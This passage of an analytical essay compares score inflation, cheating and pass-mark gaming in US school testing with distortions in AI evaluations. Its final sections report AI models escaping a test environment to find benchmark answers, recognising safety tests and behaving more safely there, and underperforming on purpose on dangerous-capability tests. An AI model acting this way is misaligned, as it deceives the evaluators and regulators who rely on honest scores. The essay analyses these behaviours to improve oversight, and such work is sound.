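Kentucky shows another problem with audit tests. The state gave schools rewards and sanctions based on its own exam, KIRIS. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the exam's large gains were real, and Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that found inflation. The same year, a report for state lawmakers recommended changes to the exam. Education Week (1998) quoted its authors as saying that without a change they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions". Following their advice would have made teachers wait at least two years for promised money.

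Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, which suggested that at least some of the state's progress was real. But schools had left some pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test, so the average may have risen only because weaker readers were missing. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The check supports the gain, but it relied partly on the state test whose results were in dispute. An audit test with no stakes can still mislead if different kinds of pupils take it in different years.

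### Teachers who changed the answers

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), tried to measure how often teachers or administrators in Chicago cheated on tests. They had the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave to every question between 1993 and 2000, about 700,000 pupil records.

They looked for two clues. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and rose very little, or fell, the next, because pupils do not keep knowledge they never had. The second was a strange pattern of answers, such as half a class giving the same answers to several hard questions in a row, or pupils missing easy questions while getting hard ones right.

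Strange answers and a suspicious jump in scores can each have an innocent explanation. A teacher might have spent months on one topic, or a class might have an excellent teacher one year and a poor one the next. In most classrooms the two clues were only weakly related, but the chance of a suspicious jump rose steeply among classrooms with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classrooms would have shown both clues by chance and treated the excess as cheating, which they put at 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year.

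This estimate of teacher cheating is probably too low. In a test on real answer sheets altered to simulate cheating, the method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases in which a teacher corrected six answers for half the class. When the same improvement came from good teaching, the method wrongly flagged it as cheating only 2 percent of the time.

In spring 2002 the Chicago school system let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe the experiment in more detail. The reading results, in points on the exam's scale, were:

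| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the official 2002 exam | Gain from 2001 to the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The average gain across Chicago was 14.3 points. On the retest, the suspected classrooms' gains fell from twice that average to slightly below it, while the other group kept its whole gain. This is strong evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching, and that a large gain is not suspicious by itself. But a supervised retest mostly catches cheating. Pupils who had learned the exam's quirks could use them again on a similar retest, so a tester has to change the kind of question to detect coaching.

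Cheating also increased with the stakes. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterwards it began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. By the researchers' strictest measure, about 1.1 percent of classrooms cheated on the test in any given subject. In low-scoring classrooms, one of the new policies raised that rate by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65. High-scoring classrooms, where neither policy posed much threat, showed no significant change. Cheating rose even though the city did not carry out its threat to close and restaff elementary schools on probation during this period.

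Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. Jacob and Levitt think that ordinary exam security could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. Exam security would do little to reduce coaching, which teachers can do openly.

### Evidence of real gains

High stakes can also improve learning. The best evidence is from the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal law that from 2002 required every state to test pupils and hold schools responsible for the results. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) found that the law improved maths among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones, but found no evidence that it improved reading. By 2007 the average gain in fourth-grade maths was about 0.23 standard deviations, close to the effect of small classes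 in Tennessee.

The pair measured achievement with NAEP, so coaching for a state exam is an unlikely explanation. Co-author Brian Jacob had also studied cheating in Chicago, so he knew that schools game tests. But the result doesn't show that gains on the states' own exams were accurate. A real gain of 0.23 would account for all of a 0.23 rise in state scores, but less than a third of a 0.80 rise.

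Texas had a similar pattern in maths. Its fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, much more than the country as a whole, but their gains on the TAAS were larger still. Another RAND study the same year accounted for pupils' backgrounds, used all seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996, and rated Texas highly. Education Next criticises Klein and colleagues for ignoring background and for their choice of NAEP tests. These are good reasons not to call the Texas system a failure, but weaker reasons to trust the TAAS, because a state can make real progress and still report gains several times larger than the real ones.

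Oddly, maths shows both the clearest real gains and, in the 1991 district, the most inflation. This may be because children learn most of their maths at school but much of their reading elsewhere. Good teaching and narrow exam preparation would then both affect maths scores more than reading scores.

Scores can also rise because pupils try harder. *The Legend of the Large MCAS Gains of 2000–2001* examines the Massachusetts state exam. Tenth-grade results were nearly flat from 1998 to 2000, then jumped in 2001, when pupils first had to pass to graduate. The state's education department attributed the jump partly to greater motivation. If it was right, some of the jump was neither new learning nor inflation, because the earlier scores had understated what pupils knew.

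A rise in effort also complicates the carry-over calculation. Pupils may not try very hard on NAEP, but this should affect every year about equally and have little effect on the trend. On a state exam, pupils may start trying much harder in the year the stakes begin, and the state gain would then exceed the NAEP gain even if nobody had taught to the test. This is less of a problem for gains that continue for years afterward.

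### How large and how general is the inflation?

The careful comparisons differ too much to give one number for score inflation. In Texas, about 30 to 40 percent of the fourth-grade reading gain carried over to NAEP. In the unnamed district, the high-stakes exam overstated third graders' maths achievement by six to eight months of schooling, but most comparisons of reading in the same year found a much smaller gap or none. In Chicago, some classrooms with very large gains kept all of them on a retest.

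Critics say the evidence is too thin to blame high stakes in general. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the case for inflation relies heavily on the 1991 study, which didn't identify its district or tests. That is a fair objection to any claim based on the 1991 study alone, but it is less persuasive now that the Texas comparison, which uses public data from a named state, also supports the case for inflation. Chicago adds a different kind of evidence, because cheating rose where the new penalties gave teachers a reason to cheat.

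It is harder to say how typical these places are. Klein and colleagues studied Texas because its results seemed strange, and its gains were famously large, so an average state may well have had less inflation. But many districts refused to take part in the 1991 study because of the political risk, and one dropped out weeks before testing. If they refused because they expected embarrassing results, the published studies could be missing some of the worst cases.

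Koretz (2015), in *Adapting the practice of measurement to the demands of test-based accountability*, argues that measurement has to change now that accountability is a main purpose of large-scale testing in the United States. The evidence supports him at least in that serious inflation is common enough that nobody should take a large gain on a high-stakes test at face value without a second test. But inflation varies too much to correct by halving every gain. If a school's score rises by 0.60 standard deviations, all of that gain or almost none of it may reflect real learning, and the size of the gain does not show which.

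## What school testing shows about pass marks and gatekeeping

Most school systems set a pass mark and act on whether a pupil passes, or on the share of pupils who pass. This throws away much of the information in the score. If the pass mark is 65, pupils who score 20 and 64 both fail, and pupils who score 65 and 95 both pass. The one-mark difference between 64 and 65 can decide whether a pupil gets a diploma.

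A pass mark also affects which pupils a school has an incentive to help. Suppose the pass mark is 65, and a teacher has 20 spare hours, each of which can raise one pupil's score by one mark. Her five pupils score 30, 52, 60, 63 and 80. If the district judges her by the average score, it makes no difference whom she tutors. If it judges her by the pass rate, she does best by spending 2 hours on the pupil with 63, 5 on the one with 60 and 13 on the one with 52, which raises the pass rate from 20 to 80 percent. The weakest pupil gets no tutoring because he would need 35 hours to pass.

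### Effort moves to pupils near the line

In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) described this kind of "educational triage" in Texas. In a later article, quoted in Education Next's *Accountability Incentives*, she reproduced advice to teachers on sorting their classes by colour. Yellow was for pupils who could pass with a little help, and red was for those with no chance that year and for "the kids that don't count". The advice was to concentrate on the yellow pupils because "They'll give you the biggest return on your investment."

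She attributes teachers' cooperation partly to how the district had come to define good teaching. If a good teacher is one whose pupils get high scores, triage can look like good teaching.

Education Next warns that most reports of triage are anecdotal. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) provides better evidence that it affects learning. The paper uses Chicago test scores to study two reforms, the district's own accountability rules of 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. After both, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The weakest pupils fell further behind their classmates, though they did not necessarily learn less than before.

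Randall Reback's study of Texas found more direct losses. According to an Education Week column that quotes his findings, schools with a strong incentive to raise reading results concentrated on particular pupils. As a result, those pupils did worse in maths and everyone else did worse in reading. Reback calls it "entirely subjective" whether this is a bad outcome, since a government may want schools to prioritise pupils below a minimum standard. That is a reasonable argument for helping pupils just short of the standard, but a poor excuse for neglecting those furthest below it.

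### Some pupils stop counting

A school can also raise its pass rate by leaving out pupils who would fail. Suppose 138 of 200 pupils would pass, or 69 percent, and the school needs 70 percent. It could teach two more pupils enough to pass, or find a reason to exclude from the test three who would fail, since 138 of 197 is just over 70 percent.

Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, looked for this behaviour in Texas in the 1990s. The state gave each school one of four ratings, based mainly on pass rates. In 1996 a school needed a 70 percent pass rate to earn the second-highest rating, and its White, Hispanic, Black and low-income pupils each had to reach that rate as a group, unless the group was very small. But the state left out pupils who were in special education, took the test in Spanish, were absent or had recently joined the district. On average, these exemptions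 covered a quarter of a school's pupils. Some pupils were exempted by accident. Until 1997, a boy whose school recorded him as Juan Garcia in autumn and John Garcia in spring could be wrongly counted as new to the district.

Cullen and Reback compared pupil groups within the same school and year and found that test exemptions rose in groups whose expected pass rate was too low for the school to earn the next rating. In their most demanding comparison, the share of exempt pupils rose by 2.3 percentage points for Hispanic groups in this position and 3.9 points for Black groups, with no clear rise for White groups. Texas had set separate requirements for each group so that schools would not neglect minority pupils, but these requirements also gave schools a reason to exempt them.

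Texas schools were slightly more likely to increase test exemptions in years when they had more to gain from them. Among schools aiming for the same rating as the year before, those with a stronger incentive were 3.4 percentage points more likely to do so. Overall exemptions fell after 1995 while pass rates kept rising, so exemptions cannot explain most of the improvement. However, much of the fall in exemptions came from a stricter definition of newcomers.

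Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, studied six large Florida counties between 1991 and 1999. In the 1996–97 school year, Florida began a new testing programme in which most disability classifications kept a pupil's score out of the school's results. The share of pupils with such a classification rose from 8.8 percent in the year before testing to 10.8 percent three years later. The share had been rising before testing began, so this increase by itself is weak evidence that testing was the cause.

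Fourth grade was the first year in which the tests counted. Among low-income third-graders without an exempt classification, the share who had one by fourth grade rose from 3.3 percent before the programme to 3.8 percent afterwards. The researchers found no significant change among better-off pupils or in the other early grades.

Their statistical models, which follow individual pupils over time, show much larger effects. One estimates that testing raised exempt classifications by 5.6 percentage points, but it doesn't account for the existing trend and is hard to reconcile with a total rise of 2 points. Models that do account for the trend still show a bigger effect on low-income pupils. I trust the direction of these results more than their size, especially since Cullen and Reback cite a comparison of states that found no link between strong accountability rules and special education rates.

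Even a small effect can matter, because special education costs nearly twice as much per pupil as ordinary schooling, and a child who does not need it may take the place of one who does. Pass marks gave schools much more to gain from excluding certain pupils, but they did not create the problem, since excluding low-scoring pupils would also raise a school's average score.

Governments responded by closing the exemptions. Texas began counting special education pupils who took the test in 1999, and No Child Left Behind required schools to test at least 95 percent of pupils. The law also required pupils with disabilities to meet the standard as a group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that this would give schools a reason to add "ringers" to that group, such as strong pupils with mild dyslexia whom they would not otherwise have classified as disabled.

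### Teachers who moved marks over the line

New York high-school students must pass the state's Regents examinations to graduate. The main pass mark is 65, and for years a score of 55 was enough for a lesser diploma. Until 2012, teachers usually graded the exams at the students' own school.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found that these teachers had often raised failing scores to passing ones. Without manipulation, the number of pupils at each score should change gradually from one score to the next. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out scores close to a pass mark, and used it to estimate how many papers should have had those scores. If teachers change marks to help pupils pass, there will be fewer papers than expected just below the pass mark and more at or just above it.

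For example, an invented exam might produce these counts:

| Score | Papers the curve predicts | Actual papers |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 66–70 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Below the line, 2,200 papers are missing, and at 65 there are 2,200 extra, so teachers moved about 44 percent of the papers that would have narrowly failed (2,200 ÷ 5,000). In real data the two counts differ a little, so Dee and colleagues averaged them.

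The researchers applied the method to 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They estimated that teachers had changed about 44 percent of the marks near the pass line, or 6 percent of all marks.

An unusual number of scores at the pass mark can have innocent causes, and the researchers checked several. Sometimes two raw totals converted to the same final score. On a 2004 biology exam, this put about twice as many pupils at 77 as at 76 or 78, so the researchers corrected for it. Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders saw the conversion chart.

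Correcting mistakes doesn't seem to explain the extra papers at the pass marks. The state required teachers to look again at maths and science papers with scores from 60 to 64, but honest corrections would lower some marks and raise some others well past 65. In those subjects, almost all the extra papers were exactly at the pass marks. The state's exams for younger children also had important pass marks, but the state graded them centrally, and their scores had no bump.

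The method misses some kinds of cheating. If a school added five marks to every paper, the whole curve would shift without creating a bump. The method also cannot identify which pupils got help.

Dee and colleagues think teachers raised marks mostly to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Rewards and penalties for schools do not seem to have been the motive. Teachers raised about 60 percent of the marks near the pass line in 2001 and 2002, before New York's two main school accountability systems began, and about 42 percent between 2008 and 2010, when both were in force. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses partly for exam results, those schools raised slightly fewer marks than the others. Local habit also mattered, since a subject department that raised many marks tended to keep doing so if its teachers stayed, but not if they had all left.

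Teachers at some schools turned about a quarter of narrow failures into passes, and at others more than half. Pupils with good behaviour records were more likely to get this help than others at the same school. Across the city, Black and Hispanic pupils with scores near the pass mark were less likely to get it than white and Asian pupils.

Extra marks helped some pupils and held others back. The researchers measured this by comparing pupils near the pass line with pupils safely above it, before and after the state stopped the practice. Getting the extra marks raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, although that estimate is much less certain. The likely reason for this reduction is that pupils who failed had to study the basics again, which prepared some of them for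 harder courses. About half of the pupils who lost the extra marks when the practice ended passed a retake within two years and graduated anyway.

After newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the line. By June, the share of marks moved had fallen from more than 60 percent to less than 20 percent. In June 2012, teachers from other schools graded the papers of about half the city's high schools at central sites. Manipulation fell to almost zero in those schools but stayed at about 12 percent in the others. It disappeared there too when they adopted central grading in 2013. Because the ban on re-marking came first, nobody can tell whether central grading alone would have been enough.

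### What failing does to a pupil

From the class of 2003 until voters ended the requirement in 2024, Massachusetts pupils had to pass tenth-grade exams in maths and English to graduate. Among pupils due to graduate in 2006, 90 percent of those who passed maths at the first attempt finished on time, compared with 50 percent of those who failed. But most of those who failed were already struggling, so many might have left school even without the exam.

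In *The Consequences of High School Exit Examinations for Struggling Low-Income Urban Students*, Papay, Murnane and Willett (2008) estimated the effect of passing by comparing pupils just above the pass mark with pupils just below it, a technique called regression discontinuity. These pupils know almost the same amount of maths, and a lucky guess can decide who passes. Suppose graduation rates rise by one percentage point with each extra mark and reach 61 percent one mark below the pass mark. Without any effect from passing, the rate at the pass mark should be about 62 percent. If it is 70 percent, passing has added about 8 points.

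Comparing pupils just above and just below the pass mark works only if nobody has tampered with the marks. In New York, the pupils just above it included some whose marks teachers had chosen to raise, so the two groups were not comparable. *On the Threshold*, a follow-up study by Papay, Mantil and Murnane (2022), checked the Massachusetts scores for a similar bump and found none.

For low-income pupils in cities, narrowly failing the maths exam reduced the chance of graduating on time by eight percentage points. It had no detectable effect on suburban pupils or better-off city pupils. Low-income city pupils were as likely to retake the exam as suburban pupils with the same score, but much less likely to pass the retake. Papay and colleagues suggest that the low-income city pupils may have had less academic support. If so, a school could reduce the harm by improving teaching between attempts,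 without changing the exam or the pass mark.

Even a test result with no official penalty may have affected whether pupils stayed in school. Low-income city pupils who narrowly failed an eighth-grade maths test were three percentage points less likely to stay in school through tenth grade than those who narrowly passed, although the diploma did not depend on that test. Perhaps they expected to fail the later exam. The researchers say they cannot separate the discouragement of failing from the encouragement of passing.

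The follow-up covered 348,306 pupils who first took the exams between 2003 and 2007. It found that the pass mark also affected better-off pupils, but later. Barely passing maths raised their chance of completing a four-year college degree by about 2 percentage points, when only 13 percent of those near the pass mark completed one. Low-income pupils had no such gain.

Papay and colleagues describe mixed results from other states. Narrowly failing the first attempt had little or no effect on graduation in Texas and California but reduced it in New Jersey. Texas pupils who failed their last attempt were less likely to graduate or start college, but they were no less likely to finish college and earned no less. These studies measure only the effects on pupils near the pass mark. An exam that hurts pupils who narrowly fail could still do more good than harm if it makes everyone else work harder.

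### Is the pass mark to blame, or the exam?

Supporters of exit exams argue that a clear requirement gives pupils a reason to study and teachers a reason to help everyone reach the standard. They also say it lets employers trust that anyone with a diploma has certain basic skills. Extra study may partly explain why the Massachusetts pass rate rose from 49 to 68 percent in 2001.

A fixed rule can also reduce favouritism. In New York, a well-behaved pupil who scored 63 was more likely to be moved up to 65 than a worse-behaved classmate, until teachers who did not know the pupils graded the papers. Abolishing the exam would not necessarily be fairer, because schools would probably rely more on course grades, which teachers also set. Dee and colleagues expect the same kind of leniency there.

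A harm comes from the pass mark rather than poor measurement if it would persist with a perfectly accurate exam. Triage would persist, because teachers would know even better which pupils were close to passing. Pupils with 64 and 65 would still have different futures despite knowing almost the same amount. A state could soften these harms by using several pass marks with smaller consequences, but that would create more thresholds around which marks could be moved. New York's score distribution had bumps at both 55 and 65, and small ones at 75 and 85, which some colleges and schools used as requirements.

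Score manipulation requires both a pass mark and an opportunity to change scores. In New York, the pass mark gave teachers a reason to add two marks to a particular paper, and local grading let them do it.

A perfect exam would eliminate the common harm of failing pupils who know enough to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and a pupil's true level is 66, but luck typically moves her score by about 3 marks either way (a standard deviation of 3). She has about a 37 percent chance of failing. If she can take the exam three times, with independent luck each time, her chance of failing all three is about 5 percent. But retakes also help pupils below the standard. A pupil whose true level is 62 has about a 16 percent chance of passing on one attempt and about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in three, even if she learns nothing in between.

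Retakes do not help if the same flaw in an exam lowers a pupil's score every time. From 2010, Massachusetts required pupils to pass a science exam to graduate, a rule it repealed in 2024. In *Introducing a High-School Exit Exam in Science*, Mantil, Papay and colleagues found that pupils still learning English were almost 8 percent of those who took the exam but 53 percent of those who never passed. Some may have known the science but struggled to read the questions, while others may have had less chance to learn it. Plainer questions would help the first group, but the second would need better science lessons.

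## Which of these distortions to expect in AI evaluations

Schools under pressure coached pupils for familiar exams, tutored those near the pass mark and found reasons to exempt the weakest. AI developers can do something similar, though they often want low scores.

The table lists predictions based on the school findings, plus one for a problem schools did not face. "Observed" means there is a documented case involving AI. "Suspected" means the evidence fits both the prediction and an innocent explanation. "Not yet tested" means the published comparisons cannot show whether the prediction is correct.

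| Prediction | Nearest match in schools | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train for tests whose form they know | Coaching | Observed on a commercial leaderboard, suspected for safeguard tests |
| Testers try less hard when a low score pays | Pupils who made little effort until the exam counted | Suspected |
| Removing a skill lowers the tested score more than the ability | Narrow teaching, in reverse | Not yet tested |
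| Effort gathers on models near a threshold | Tutoring pupils near the pass mark, and raising marks to 65 | Suspected |
| Developers keep models internal, or split them into versions, so that a rule does not apply | Exempting weak pupils | Gaps in the rules observed, deliberate use of them suspected |
| The model recognises the test and performs differently | None | Observed for safety tests, suspected for real capability evaluations |

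### Training for a known test

The clearest case comes from ordinary commercial competition. In April 2025, Meta submitted a chat model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, where it briefly ranked second. Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* that Meta released a different Maverick model to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's submission policy as LMArena expected, and then revised the policy.

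The evidence that developers commonly tune their models for benchmarks is weaker. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the gap between the estimates: Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

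A model can also cheat without help from its developer. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

On a dangerous capability evaluation, all of this would make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer has little reason to do it on purpose. On a safeguard test, however, a high score helps the developer. Yu and colleagues found that 81 percent of the safety benchmarks they reviewed cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. A developer that has the prompts can train its model to refuse them. Refusal rates should therefore rise faster on published jailbreaks than on new ones.

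### Testing less hard when a low score pays

Weak elicitation is probably the most common distortion, because it saves time and doesn't require anyone to decide to deceive. It is also hard to document. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their own evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible, and that competition shortens the time for attacking the model. But the paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how hard any company tried. Anthropic has admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation, which fits the argument, but a rushed team with no stake in the result might have made the same omissions.

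Outsiders can also test a model too lightly. British and American government testers had no obvious stake in a low score when they examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, but they ran only some of their evaluations because of how the model was hosted. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that this made their overall estimate of the model's ability less certain.

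Reviewers can compare the effort a company puts into testing for dangerous capabilities with the effort it makes when it wants a high score. For most of the benchmarks in its October 2026 launch announcement, Moonshot ran its new model at maximum reasoning effort inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. A reviewer should expect at least as much effort on the dangerous tasks, and should be suspicious if the report does not describe that effort.

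### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of a skill

The model in that announcement was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi site describes it as a version of K3 with much more training. Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 4 November, which would let anyone download and modify the model.

During the extra training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

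Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to build an attack that can run any code it likes. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

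| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro separates the effect of the cuts from the effect of the extra training. Without the cuts, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot's model was therefore a little worse at hacking than it would have been without the cuts, but still far better than the previous model.

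Even the 9.5 points may be partly luck. The four scores match 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks out of 21. The test could also have had 42 or 63 tasks, but if it had only 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks. Two equally able models could easily differ by that much. Luck can't plausibly explain the rise from 7 to 17 tasks.

Even if the drop is real, the score may have fallen more than the underlying ability. The missing material probably included facts and routines that an attacker could give back to the model in a prompt or through further training, and the model would still have the general skill at reading and writing code that makes them useful.

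Saturation may instead have hidden some of the cuts' effect, because the version without them scored close to the top of the test. The cuts might have mattered more on harder tasks, or on tasks where the model had to find the flaw without a hint.

The number of attempts matters too. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solves 81 percent of tasks in three attempts would have a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, where

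1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.81

This gives a *p* of about 43 percent, against 54 percent for the version without the cuts. With five attempts, the released model would solve about 94 percent of the tasks, more than the other version solved with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model would need more than five attempts to catch up, but attackers are not limited to three.

No threshold forced Moonshot to do any of this. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, but they were still a draft open for public comment (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Moonshot said it acted because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. So the case shows that a developer can change a danger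 score by choosing its training data, but not that a penalty would lead a developer to do so.

The K3.1 Pro case also shows a weakness in judging a model by comparing it with its rivals. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. There is no sign that Moonshot intended this, but a company that wanted to claim it had not advanced the frontier could do so with a very small change. The rule also becomes looser each time a competitor releases a stronger model.

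Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the 90.5 percent figure. A company trying to make its model look harmless would have withheld it. Maier's suggestion to ask other developers for the same comparison is a good one, and they should preferably include the number of tasks.

### Results near a threshold

A developer would be doing the equivalent of tutoring pupils near the pass mark if it barely examined models far below a threshold but kept reanalysing one that seemed slightly above it. Published results would then cluster just below the threshold.

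Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is one suggestive case. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic meets the threshold even if it only expects the doubling, as long as AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

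The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

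A figure of 1.97 against a line at 2 looks like one of New York's adjusted exam marks, but the New York researchers could find a bump because they had a huge number of exams, and a single figure can't show one. If progress was speeding up through the year, it had to pass 1.97 on its way to 2. The number is also far less precise than it looks, since METR's later estimate from benchmark scores had a margin of 1.5 to 2.8. The stronger reason for suspicion is that Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private, in the direction that suited it.

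Outsiders can do little to investigate this further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement.

### Models that a rule misses

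An AI developer can sometimes arrange its work so that a rule does not cover a model, much as Texas schools could leave some pupils out of their pass rates.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted around 20 models above this threshold and described ways to make a model more capable without crossing it. For example, a developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or let the model do more computing each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the threshold does not count the computing a model does when it answers.

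A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold, and then let it work a hundred times longer on each hard problem. That model might do better than a rival's model that used twice as many training calculations and answers quickly, but only the rival's model would trigger the presumption. Under the Act, the European Commission can still decide that a model has high-impact capabilities, however many calculations its training took.

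New versions create a similar problem. K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, yet it scored 81 percent on Moonshot's hacking test, up from K3's 33 percent. A rule that required new evaluations only for new base models would have missed the whole increase. Meta's Maverick submission created the reverse problem because two different models had similar names, so readers could mistake one model's result for the other's.

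A developer can also keep a model for its own use. *Beyond Training* reports that the EU AI Act has exceptions for internal deployment. California's law is stricter, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that the law requires reporting on the risks of internal use. The EU exceptions matter most for automated AI research, because a model can speed up a company's research without any customer using it.

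None of this shows that a developer has used these gaps to avoid a rule. Companies have many ordinary reasons to keep a model internal or build on an old one, and both are often cheaper. In Texas, exemptions rose where schools had the most to gain from them, which made an innocent explanation less likely. There is no comparable evidence for AI yet, because there are so few developers and the rules are so recent.

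### A test-taker that may recognise the test

Pupils know when they are taking an exam, but a capability evaluation is supposed to show what a model would do for a real attacker, so it matters whether the model responds differently to a test than it would to that attacker.

Volkswagen is an example of this. Like the police in Campbell's example, the company wanted a low number, in its case a low emissions reading. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory. The software changed the engine settings during the test to lower emissions, but the cars polluted far more on real roads.

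Regulators call such software a defeat device. Ferrara applies the term to AI systems that meet three conditions: something in the input distinguishes a test from normal use, the system's behaviour changes in a way nobody has declared, and the change improves the official result. A model that gives poor answers only when a question looks like part of a danger test would fit this definition, while a model that openly refuses dangerous requests does not.

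*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models recognise safety tests and behave more safely in them, and that large models and models that reason before answering do this more often. Other researchers have shown that models can selectively underperform on dangerous capability tests, and *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that this could keep a model below a regulatory threshold.

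Rerunning an unreliable test, the usual remedy, would not help if the model deliberately does badly on tasks it recognises as tests. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 40. If it recognises half of the tasks as tests and answers those badly, it will solve only about 30. Ten more runs would each give about the same score, making the testers more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model is below the threshold.

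The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker on blame, because Volkswagen's engineers installed the software deliberately. A language model may have picked up the behaviour in training, perhaps, as Fan and colleagues suggest, from text about people who adapt to their examiners. Ferrara's definition covers both cases because it is based only on behaviour. That is useful to testers, since the score is equally wrong either way, but he also chose the term because it implies a violation. It would be fair to hold developers responsible for checking whether their models do this, but not to treat a positive result as proof that someone cheated.

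His definition is also rather broad. He counts memorised benchmark answers as a defeat device, although a model can remember an answer without detecting a test.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured its cars' emissions on real roads. Many AI risks have no acceptable equivalent of this check, because it would mean, for example, waiting for someone to use a model to develop biological weapons to learn how much it helps.

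### Unwelcome results that companies acted on

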